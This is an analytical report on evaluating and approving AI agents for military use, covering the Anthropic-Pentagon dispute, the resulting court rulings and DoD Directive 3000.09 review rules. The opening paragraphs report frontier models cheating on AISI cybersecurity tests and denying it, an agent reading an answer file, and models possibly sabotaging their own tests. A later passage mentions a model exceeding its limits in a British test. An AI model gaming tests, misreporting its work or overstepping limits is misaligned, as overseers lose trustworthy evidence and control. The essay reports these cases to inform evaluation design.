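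Test scores can also mislead because agents may cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in an AISI study cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. AISI regards its counts as minimums because its monitor may have missed some cases. In a military exercise, an agent could locate every hidden missile launcher by reading the organisers' answer file.

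Some models help to build their own tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that developers used Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.3-Codex to debug the software that evaluated them. This saves engineers' time, but the model and its test can then share an error, as the Mark 14 torpedo and its depth recorder did. IAPS also warns that a model with harmful aims could sabotage the test.

### What each evaluator can observe

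| Evaluator | Can observe | Often cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, the model's internal workings and its behaviour across many other uses | Classified missions and what commanders did with the agent's advice |
| Operator | The live situation and which options the staff accepted or rejected | Why the agent proposed an option, and how often it would have proposed a different one |
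| Independent tester | Results on hidden test cases, variation across repeated runs, and differences between suppliers | Training data and internal workings without the developer's help, or the full range of wartime conditions |

Suppose an agent advises moving the screening unit an hour before the attack. An experienced officer might reject the advice without knowing whether it was a fluke. A tester could run the agent 100 times from the same point and find that it gives the same advice eight times, but only if the headquarters had recorded the agent's memory, its messages and everything it read. The developer could then look for the cause inside the model, perhaps without clearance to see the battle plan.

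The three would have to agree in advance on what to record and who could see it. Otherwise the evidence could be missing, as it was for most Patriot engagements in the Gulf War. But an enemy who obtained an agent's records would learn what the headquarters knew and intended, so a force has good reason to restrict them. It could give a few cleared testers full access without releasing the records more widely.

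### Approving an agent for a limited time

The August 2026 paper recommends naming an owner for uncertainty that testing can't remove and setting conditions under which the evidence expires. Someone must then keep renewing the approval.

For example, an official might approve an agent to recommend movements of supply units, but not combat units, for 60 days. The approval would lapse early if the supplier changed the model, if the staff connected a new database, or if the agent's recommendations differed too often from those of its frozen copy. A named officer would be responsible for errors in the agent's memory, which the tests could not rule out. The paper also cites American rules for medical devices, which let a manufacturer and the regulator agree in advance on a limited range of future changes. A similar arrangement could spare testers from starting again after every small update.

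Nobody yet knows how much change should cancel an approval. Suppose a monitor checks each agent every day and raises an alarm above a threshold that a stable agent would exceed on 1% of days. The headquarters would get three or four false alarms a year from each agent. With 50 agents, it would get one about every other day, and the staff would soon learn to ignore them. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but let a faulty agent keep operating for longer.

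An expiry date on approval also means little if the headquarters can't function without the agent. If officers have stopped practising the work themselves, an official who should withdraw approval in the middle of a battle will be under great pressure to extend it. A force that wants to remain able to withdraw approval would have to rehearse without the agent and budget for those rehearsals as part of the cost of using it.

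## Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's claim to decide

A headquarters that depends on an AI model also depends on the company that supplies it. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them in fully autonomous weapons because it considered them too unreliable. The Pentagon replied that a supplier had no right to set such a limit, and it tried to shut the company out of defence work. Unlike the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, Raytheon and BAE Systems, which had all vouched for their own products while others doubted them, Anthropic doubted that its own product was reliable enough for this use.

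### The contract and the deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputed. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned the mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon was content with these terms at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

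That autumn the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI models. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into all its contracts for AI services.

The Pentagon grew more suspicious of Anthropic after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, on 3 January. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions made him doubt whether the company would keep its software working. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding,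 and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that he had no objection to how it had used Claude.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

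Amodei refused a day before the deadline, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He supported partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

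On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close". By then, US forces were using Claude through Maven in the war against Iran.

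### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* lists the company's three "red lines", one of which rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons.

OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes" and stops the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause doesn't stop the model from directing it independently. The Pentagon can also change its own policy. The blogger drew337494, in *Perfectly Transparent*, mocks the clause for not quite prohibiting such uses. OpenAI maintained that the contract locked in the law as it stood,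 but Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue from the published wording and 150 years of Supreme Court precedent that it probably doesn't.

OpenAI's technical safeguards may matter more. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that the company provides its models only through the cloud and not on "edge devices", such as the computer inside a drone. It also says that OpenAI runs its own safety software, including classifiers that check whether anyone is crossing its red lines. A drone that has to operate under jamming can't depend on a model in a data centre. But a model in the cloud could still choose targets before launch, or during flight for drones that stay connected.

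Anthropic had less technical control over Claude Gov than OpenAI describes having over its models. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was using it. Its contract banned autonomous warfare, but it could not enforce the ban through the software. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's written limit but accepted monitoring software that OpenAI runs and updates.

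In a leaked internal post, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since he ran a competitor that had just lost the Pentagon's business. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he apologised for the tone and said the post did not reflect his considered views.

The Pentagon also has agreements with Google and xAI, and Hegseth's January order applies to any contract for AI services. The Intercept sued to obtain contract records for all four companies, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the records as evidence of an intimate relationship with the military. Voters should be able to learn what limits a supplier has accepted on lethal use without anyone having to sue.

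### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
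| Ruling | Designation unlawful (27 August 2026) | Designation lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them in August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She saw no sign that Anthropic would sabotage its models, and thought that officials who really feared sabotage would not have kept discussing the use of Mythos, the company's newest model.

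Lin also found fault with who assessed the risk. The Pentagon's rules call for an assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Instead, Michael wrote a four-page assessment while negotiating against Anthropic. The government later dropped his main argument, that the company could disable Claude in the middle of an operation.

The appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the second designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges' interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. In September the court upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Although Anthropic has no remote switch, it shapes each new version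 of Claude through training, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions "trapped in amber". *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Katsas as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" a version designed to prevent uses it considered necessary.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and subversion, not a contractor's open insistence on a restriction. She warned that the next supplier would also have to choose between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking the same label.

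On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude. According to MeriTalk, Michael said in June that the move to other suppliers was about two-thirds complete.

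Both courts were deciding what the government may do to a supplier that refuses, and neither had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough for an autonomous weapon.

### What Anthropic showed about reliability

Amodei's public statement gives no error rates, test results, or examples of Claude choosing the wrong target. According to Lin's order, Amodei justified the ban in emails to Michael by citing Claude's training and testing, and the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The order gives no figures from those tests either.

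Some general evidence supported him. Neither side disputed in court that language models can act against their developers' aims, or that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. This evidence justifies caution, but it doesn't show how often Claude would mistake a bus for a troop carrier.

Amodei's claim was also broad. It covered both a gun that shoots down missiles over empty sea and a drone that hunts people through a city, although the two must act at different speeds and different errors are acceptable in each. It also covered every company's frontier models, and Anthropic knew much less about its rivals' models than about its own.

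Anthropic could reply that anyone who wants to field a weapon should have to show that it works. With no trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is 100%. A supplier doesn't need to prove that its product is dangerous before declining to sell it for an untested use. That reasoning justifies the refusal, but it doesn't support Amodei's claim that frontier AI was not reliable enough, only the weaker claim that nobody had shown that it was.

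A few trials might have been enough to support the stronger claim, since they can expose a bad system, as Lockwood's net tests did. Suppose a force will tolerate one wrong attack in 1,000 missions, and Claude makes two in 100 simulated missions. A system that just met the standard would make at least two in 100 only about 0.5% of the time. Anthropic may have had good reasons to hide the details from America's enemies, but it could have published the totals.

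Five months later, Mythos 5 exceeded its limits in a British cybersecurity test. This was better evidence of unreliability, but it was not a weapons test, and Amodei could not have relied on it in February.

### What the Pentagon disputed

In Lin's account of the case, the Pentagon never argues that Claude could safely run an autonomous weapon. Hegseth had told Amodei that his concerns were understandable. In his post of 27 February, Hegseth disputed Anthropic's right to impose the limit, accusing the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

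The Pentagon also raised a reliability problem. Michael called Claude a "black box" and feared that Anthropic might make a new version refuse a mission the company disapproved of. A commander who needs an answer would consider a refusal a failure, whatever the supplier's motive. Something similar had happened on a small scale in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin found no evidence that anyone at the agency suspected malice.

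In court, both sides made arguments that weakened their own positions on who should judge a model. Anthropic argued that it could not slip in a sabotaged version because the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before using it, with prompts that imitate real tasks and without Anthropic's supervision. If these tests are good enough to detect sabotage, the Pentagon could argue that it can also test the model for use in a weapon. The Pentagon argued that its tests could miss hidden changes because AI is so opaque. If so, it would also struggle to certify a model to choose targets.

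Anthropic has a better way to resolve its difficulty than the Pentagon does. Testers can fairly easily compare a new model's answers with the old one's, but they need realistic missions and many runs to measure how often a weapon would attack the wrong vehicle.

### What Anthropic stood to gain and lose

Anthropic's admission deserves weight because it could cost the company money. Anthropic risked an agreement worth up to $200 million, and Amodei refused after Hegseth had threatened to do much worse than cancel it. The company later estimated that the government's measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. The threat to its business was real, although it produced that estimate for a lawsuit in which large losses helped its case.

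Refusing also had benefits for Anthropic. The company presents itself as the AI company most concerned with safety, and a public fight over autonomous weapons advertised this to customers and to engineers it might want to hire. The government cited reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the months after the designation, but Lin gave them little weight because by then her injunction had protected the company from most of the damage. A supplier also has a reason to stress its model's faults in autonomous weapons, because it would suffer badly if the model killed many civilians.

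A developer concerned only with sales might warn buyers about 40% of its unfit products and 5% of its fit ones. If a product has a 50% chance of being unfit, a warning from this developer raises that chance to 89%, while silence lowers it only to 39%. Now suppose that warnings also improve the developer's reputation, so it warns about 60% of unfit products and 30% of fit ones. A warning then raises the chance only to 67%. These invented rates illustrate why a developer's "no" generally deserves more trust than its "yes", and why it deserves less trust if saying no is good publicity.

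Anthropic told the court that giving up its restrictions would contradict "our deeply held values", so it might have refused even if Claude had tested well. But Amodei was open to fully autonomous weapons in the future, which suggests that he did not object to them on principle. He could have removed much of the doubt about Anthropic's motives by naming the test results that would make it lift the ban. Because he named none, the Pentagon had no way to satisfy the company except to wait for it to change its mind.

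Candour about one use of Claude also doesn't show that it is reliable in others. Amodei's statement lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among the jobs Claude was already doing for the military. Mistakes in either can get people killed, and he offered no evidence of how reliable Claude was at them.

### The case for letting the developer refuse

Anthropic sees how Claude fails across a vast number of civilian uses and can study the model's internal workings. It knows which faults its engineers fixed and which they only made rarer. A military test team would take a long time to learn the same things, and might learn some of them in combat.

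Refusing to supply a product is also a much smaller power than Hegseth's word "veto" implies. Anthropic could withhold Claude, but it could not stop the Pentagon from buying another model, and Amodei offered to help it switch. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier. OpenAI signed within hours, so the refusal probably did little to delay any weapon. The refusal would have been closer to a veto if Anthropic had been the only company with a capable model.

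The best argument for protecting such refusals is that punishing one supplier discourages others from reporting faults. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies said that the government's measures would discourage debate among those who best understand the technology's dangers. Suppose engineers at another company find that their model confuses ambulances with military trucks in fog. If their employer could lose all its federal business because they reported the fault, they would have a strong reason to keep quiet, and the Pentagon would lose its easiest source of warnings.

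But Anthropic was badly placed to judge military uses. It could not read the Pentagon's prompts, so it had little direct knowledge of how Claude performed on real missions. It also knew much less than the Pentagon about the sensors, enemies and rules of engagement that would affect Claude's behaviour in a weapon. Amodei acknowledged part of this when he wrote to Michael that he was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations.

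### The case for letting the Pentagon decide

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary or withhold money, but they can do none of this to Amodei. Even people who approve of his judgement might not want other suppliers to have the same power. A supplier with large sales in China might refuse to let its model help defend Taiwan, and might also blame reliability. The Pentagon could not easily tell whether the warning was honest.

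A supplier also writes its restrictions long before it knows the mission. Suppose 200 drones attack a base whose crews can engage only 20 of them by hand. An autonomous defence that sometimes fires at the wrong object may be far better than none, and the officer in command has seconds to choose. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon that it would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross a red line. If that is accurate, it was a terrible proposal, because a crew under attack may not have time to call. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado had about a minute to decide.

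Amodei insists that Anthropic never wanted to take part in operational decisions, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any role beyond its usage policy. But if the company could grant an exception during an operation, it would have been taking part in that operation.

The problem gets worse with more suppliers. If a weapon combines models from five companies, each with its own forbidden uses, a commander can use it only for missions that all five allow. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty such control creates for the military.

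American law also makes testing the buyer's job, and the Pentagon is equipped to do it, with test ranges, captured enemy weapons and secret intelligence about what its forces will face. No AI company could reproduce these, and few people would want one to.

All this supports the Pentagon's right to decide, but it doesn't show that a weapon works. Limiting the military to "all lawful uses" doesn't ensure that either. The law of war forbids weapons that can't be aimed at a military target, but it sets no maximum error rate, so even the unreliable Mark 14 torpedo was lawful. By the time Hegseth demanded the clause, he had cut most of the civilian staff in the Pentagon's test office. Elected politicians can hold the military to account only for what they know about, and the leaders of the House committee that oversees the armed forces did not know how the military was using AI against Iran.

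### Why neither side's word is enough

Outsiders would have had no evidence to check, whichever side had won the argument. Anthropic asked people to trust test results it had not published, while the Pentagon asked them to trust tests it controlled, for a use it had not specified. The joint research that Amodei offered might well have produced a better model, but it would still have left the verdict to two parties with a stake in it.

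Anthropic and the Pentagon could instead have given a narrower question to testers who worked for neither, such as whether Claude could pick out warships for an unmanned boat in a closed stretch of sea. Anthropic would have supplied the model and a list of its known faults, and the Pentagon would have supplied the scenarios. Before seeing any results, the Pentagon would have stated how many wrong attacks it would accept.

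Anthropic could still have refused if Claude had met that standard, but it would have had to defend the refusal on moral grounds. If Claude had failed, Hegseth would have known the error rate when deciding whether to look for another supplier or accept the risk.

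## Senior review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon told Anthropic that a supplier had no right to decide how the military could use its model. Under the Department of Defense's own Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. These officials all work for the department that wants the weapon, and the public does not know whether they have ever rejected one.

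Directive 3000.09 requires only that a weapon's design allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It doesn't mean that someone must control the weapon during an attack. Pentagon officials and foreign leaders often say that US policy requires a person to approve each attack. Horowitz (2025), who used to run the Pentagon office that receives the requests for review, calls this a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

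### Which weapons need review

Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends mainly on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a particular model. A drone sent to destroy the six tanks at a certain bridge is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to destroy any tank of a given model in the valley is autonomous.

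Semi-autonomous weapons don't need senior review. The directive also exempts three kinds of autonomous weapon:

- Weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships or aircraft, or bases with people in them, against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle by hand. An operator must supervise them, and they may target only equipment, not people.
- Weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, under the same two conditions.
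- Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some jammers.

For some typical weapons, the definitions give these results:

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that proposes targets for people to approve | No | An operator selects the targets |
| Drone that pursues the vehicle its pilot marked | No | An operator selected the vehicle |
| Supervised missile defence for an occupied base | No | It defends people and targets equipment |
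| Drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks them | Yes | The operator chose a type of target, not particular tanks |
| Sentry gun that fires at intruders by itself | Yes | The defensive exemption doesn't cover human targets |

The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles, so an AI agent that attacks an enemy's computers needs no approval under it.

Missile defences need an exemption because their crews have little time to react. But the exemption would probably also cover a new weapon like the Patriot, which shot down a British Tornado in 2003. Such a weapon would still need ordinary testing, but the directive would not require a senior official to review the results.

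The service that wants a weapon is responsible for submitting it for review, so it also makes the first judgement about whether the weapon is exempt. The directive calls for a written record of that judgement before development and again before fielding. A service that is unsure can ask a working group of officials for advice, but the directive doesn't require it to. Whether a weapon is exempt may depend on a small difference, such as software that lets a drone search for its own targets instead of pursuing a marked vehicle. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that goes beyond its exemption.

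### Who signs

Before formal development, a weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second most senior military officer. Before fielding, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. Any one of the three officials at each stage can stop the weapon unless the department waives the review.

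These officials neither design the weapon nor command the unit that will use it, and they are senior enough to resist a programme manager who wants quick approval. But the under secretaries answer to a Secretary of Defense who may also want the weapon quickly. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon against Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons. A new autonomous weapon that needs review can't enter development without his approval.

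The director of the test office does not sign, but the office has a representative in the working group that supports the reviewers, alongside the department's lawyers, its AI office and the military's Joint Staff. Every member of the group must be a government employee or on active military duty. This rule keeps out contractors, but it also excludes outside experts.

### What the reviewers must see

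Before development, the reviewers examine a design and a set of plans. They must verify that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will otherwise stop or ask for instructions. The design must account for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. The plans must provide for testing the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and the department's lawyers must have completed a preliminary legal review.

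Before a service fields the weapon, the reviewers need test results that assess its reliability and effectiveness and show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The service must have a way to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could cause failures. Operators need adequate training and controls they can understand, and the lawyers must have finished their review.

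The directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it calls for stricter testing where an error would do more harm. No single limit would suit every weapon, but the directive also doesn't require reviewers to set a limit for each weapon before they see its test results. If a drone makes no wrong attack in 60 test runs, the upper bound on its error rate is about 5%. One set of reviewers could approve the drone for open desert, another could reject it for a road full of refugees, and a third could approve it for that road without breaching any error limit in the directive.

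The directive's testing rules cover both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however they are bought and whether or not the test office oversees them. The directive counts using a prototype in operations as fielding, so a service can't avoid the rules by calling a weapon a prototype. But the test office approves test plans only for major programmes and others on its oversight list. For the rest, the same service that wants the weapon also plans and judges the tests.

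### When software changes

After a weapon's initial operational test, any further change needs enough testing to show that it hasn't weakened critical safety features. Under the directive, automated tools are the preferred way to do this testing, which makes sense if engineers update the software every week.

Testers must also look for new or altered "operating states", which for a drone might include searching, tracking and attacking. Each new or altered state needs additional tests. If an update changes how the weapon moves from one state to another, testers may have to repeat operational testing of the whole system. The test office decides how much retesting is necessary.

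These rules fit conventional software better than a retrained AI model. After retraining, the drone might still search, track and attack in the same order, and obey a command to stop, but mistake ambulances for army trucks. A test limited to its safety features and operating states could miss that mistake. The directive separately requires the service to watch for changes that call for more testing to prevent unintended attacks, so a conscientious test team would also check target recognition.

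An approved weapon needs a new senior review only if changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside the original approval. The need for a new review therefore depends heavily on how that approval was worded. Moving a drone from open country to a city would require another review if officials had approved it "for use against armoured vehicles in open country", but might not if they had approved it "for use against military vehicles".

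Small changes can also add up. Suppose each weekly update alters the drone's decision on 2% of the objects it might see, chosen at random. After 26 updates, the decision will have changed at least once for 1 − 0.98^26, or 41%, of those objects. No single update was substantial, but the drone is now very different from the one the officials approved. The directive rightly sets the previously approved version as the baseline, but someone has to remember to compare the weapon with it.

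### The waiver

Any of the four officials involved in the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define the phrase or specify how long a waiver lasts. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that waivers offer a way to avoid review and called for more transparency.

The waiver covers the senior review but not the directive's separate testing rules. A service with a waiver must still test the weapon, although the senior officials no longer have to verify that it did. This distinction is sensible in principle, because in an emergency a few days of testing may be more useful than approval from three senior officials.

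The Deputy Secretary, who can waive the review of an autonomous weapon, also has a stake in its result. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* puts a single manager in charge of integrating all the department's unmanned and autonomous programmes. That manager, whose job is to get such weapons into service, reports directly to the Deputy Secretary.

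### The reviews nobody will discuss

In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Horowitz confirmed before the 2023 rewrite that this was still true, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.

Breaking Defense suggested two explanations for the 2019 statement. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous and lethal enough to need review, or perhaps the department had waived the review for any that were. The services may also have designed their weapons to stay within the exemptions. If so, the rule may have been working, by leading them to keep an operator in charge of selecting targets. Or they may have avoided useful weapons because they feared a long argument with three senior officials.

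Since the directive was rewritten, the Pentagon has said almost nothing about its reviews. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a senior official who said that August that the review process had started but was "not unclassified". A spokesperson then declined to say whether any weapon had gone through it. The department has good reason to keep the details of new weapons secret, but publishing how many it has reviewed and rejected probably wouldn't help its enemies.

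A law passed in December 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to report to Congress every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, so Congress should know more than the public does. The public can't tell how many weapons the reviewers have examined, if any, or whether they have ever found a fault that the testers missed.

### What project teams know about their own systems

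Senior officials don't test weapons themselves but depend on files from the teams below them. Extra signatures add little if they all rest on the same flawed report, as with the Nimrod.

An audit in October 2026 gives some idea of how Pentagon teams assess their own work. Of ten AI project teams, six had identified operational risks. Four said their requirements did not match the department's responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after it was fielded. The department's responsible-AI division had filled only three of its ten posts.

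Ten projects are too few to give a reliable rate for the whole department. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% range for the share that didn't know about monitoring would be 7% to 65%. The answers are still worth taking seriously, because a team has little reason to invent gaps in its own plans. Identifying risks is a good sign. The projects that identified none may have had simple systems or not looked very hard.

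If one of the teams that didn't know about monitoring was building a weapon that needed senior review, the reviewers should have refused to approve it for fielding until the team found out. An exempt weapon needs monitoring too, but no senior official has to confirm that the monitoring exists. The directive also requires reviewers to check that a weapon's AI will follow the department's principles, but a division with seven of its ten posts empty can't give them much help.

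### The January strategy

Two parts of Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy could weaken the directive. One is the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements that are not in statute, and the other is the 30-day deadline for adopting new frontier models. Shephard Media's *US pledges to become "AI-first warfighting force* describes another part of the strategy, a project called Swarm Forge, in which combat units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI. Like Ukraine's feedback from the front, these trials could reveal common faults quickly.

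The testing rules in Directive 3000.09 are department policy, not law, so the board could apparently waive tests that are still required under the directive's own waiver. There is no public evidence that it has done so for an autonomous weapon.

The 30-day rule is also hard to reconcile with the directive. If a weapon that needed senior review ran on a frontier model, replacing the model could change the weapon's algorithms enough to require new tests and both approvals again. A force could hardly do all that properly in a month, so it would have to leave the weapon on an older model, treat the replacement as a minor change, or ask for a waiver.

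### The June memorandum and the case for speed

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated version. Since 2023 the law has required the Secretary to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it, so Congress may learn of a new text before the public does.

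The memorandum argues that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption", while competitors built autonomous weapons "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It says AI can protect American troops and make attacks more precise, with less harm to civilians. The Pentagon's memo on unmanned systems adds that America's adversaries together produce millions of them a year, while the United States has been slow to field its own in large numbers.

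This is a serious argument. If an enemy can send thousands of drones at once, a force that waits for perfect defences may lose before they are ready. The claim about civilians also has some basis, since a weapon that recognises its target can use a smaller warhead than one that must destroy everything nearby. But that benefit depends on the weapon recognising the right target, which the tests are meant to check.

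It is much less clear that the senior review slowed anything down. If the 2019 statement was accurate, no weapon went through the review in its first six years, so it delayed none directly. It could have discouraged the services from proposing weapons, but the memorandum gives no example of this.

The memorandum still calls for "rigorous" testing and more research on reliability, which it defines as performing as required, without failure, "under given conditions". It also asks officials to plan an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. The Secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. The president's science adviser and the national cyber director review those methods. The memorandum gives the Pentagon's test office no part in this work.

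A yearly review also has advantages. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle, and the 2012 text had changed little in the decade before its 2023 rewrite. AI changes too quickly for such infrequent revision. The risk of yearly review is that a weapon could be approved for development under one set of rules and then considered for fielding under a looser set. The reviewers could prevent this by holding each weapon to the standard in its first approval unless they publish a reason for changing it.

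CSIS also proposes treating the whole chain of software that finds, tracks and attacks targets as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon wrote this into its rules, some targeting software that doesn't currently get senior review might need it.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, objected to the 90-day deadline. In his letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if it shortened testing or restricted commanders' judgement. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports his warning that an accident could lead a host country to close its bases or airspace to American forces. He added that an enemy might deliberately cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

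### What Congress has passed and proposed

Congress has so far mostly asked to be kept informed. Besides the notices of changes and the annual reports, a law of December 2025 requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver issued under the directive. According to ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, the notice must include a description of the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its duration, and part of the notice can be classified.

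The requirement to notify Congress makes it harder to waive a review quietly, but the notice can arrive a month after the waiver, when troops may already be using the weapon. The department might also avoid giving notice if the Barrier Removal Board waived a weapon's tests under its own authority, because the department could argue that it had issued no waiver under the directive.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) report in *The NDAA* that the same December 2025 act contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Many are meant to speed up adoption, while others require the Pentagon to develop standards for governing its AI. None of the laws sets a reliability standard that autonomous weapons must meet.

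The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026, in its version of the annual defence bill for 2027. The committee's Republican majority accepted most of the language of the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the committee's bill would put the senior review into law, add criteria for testing, and require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon. The weapon would also have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. Investigators badly needed such records after the Patriot's engagements in the Gulf War.

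The bill would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than disasters. Exercises had exposed poor friend-or-foe equipment before the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and a central record might have made that problem harder to ignore.

Putting the rules into law would prevent a Secretary from weakening them by rewriting the directive. It would also prevent the Barrier Removal Board from waiving them, because the board cannot waive statutory requirements. The bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and it does not oppose the weapons themselves.

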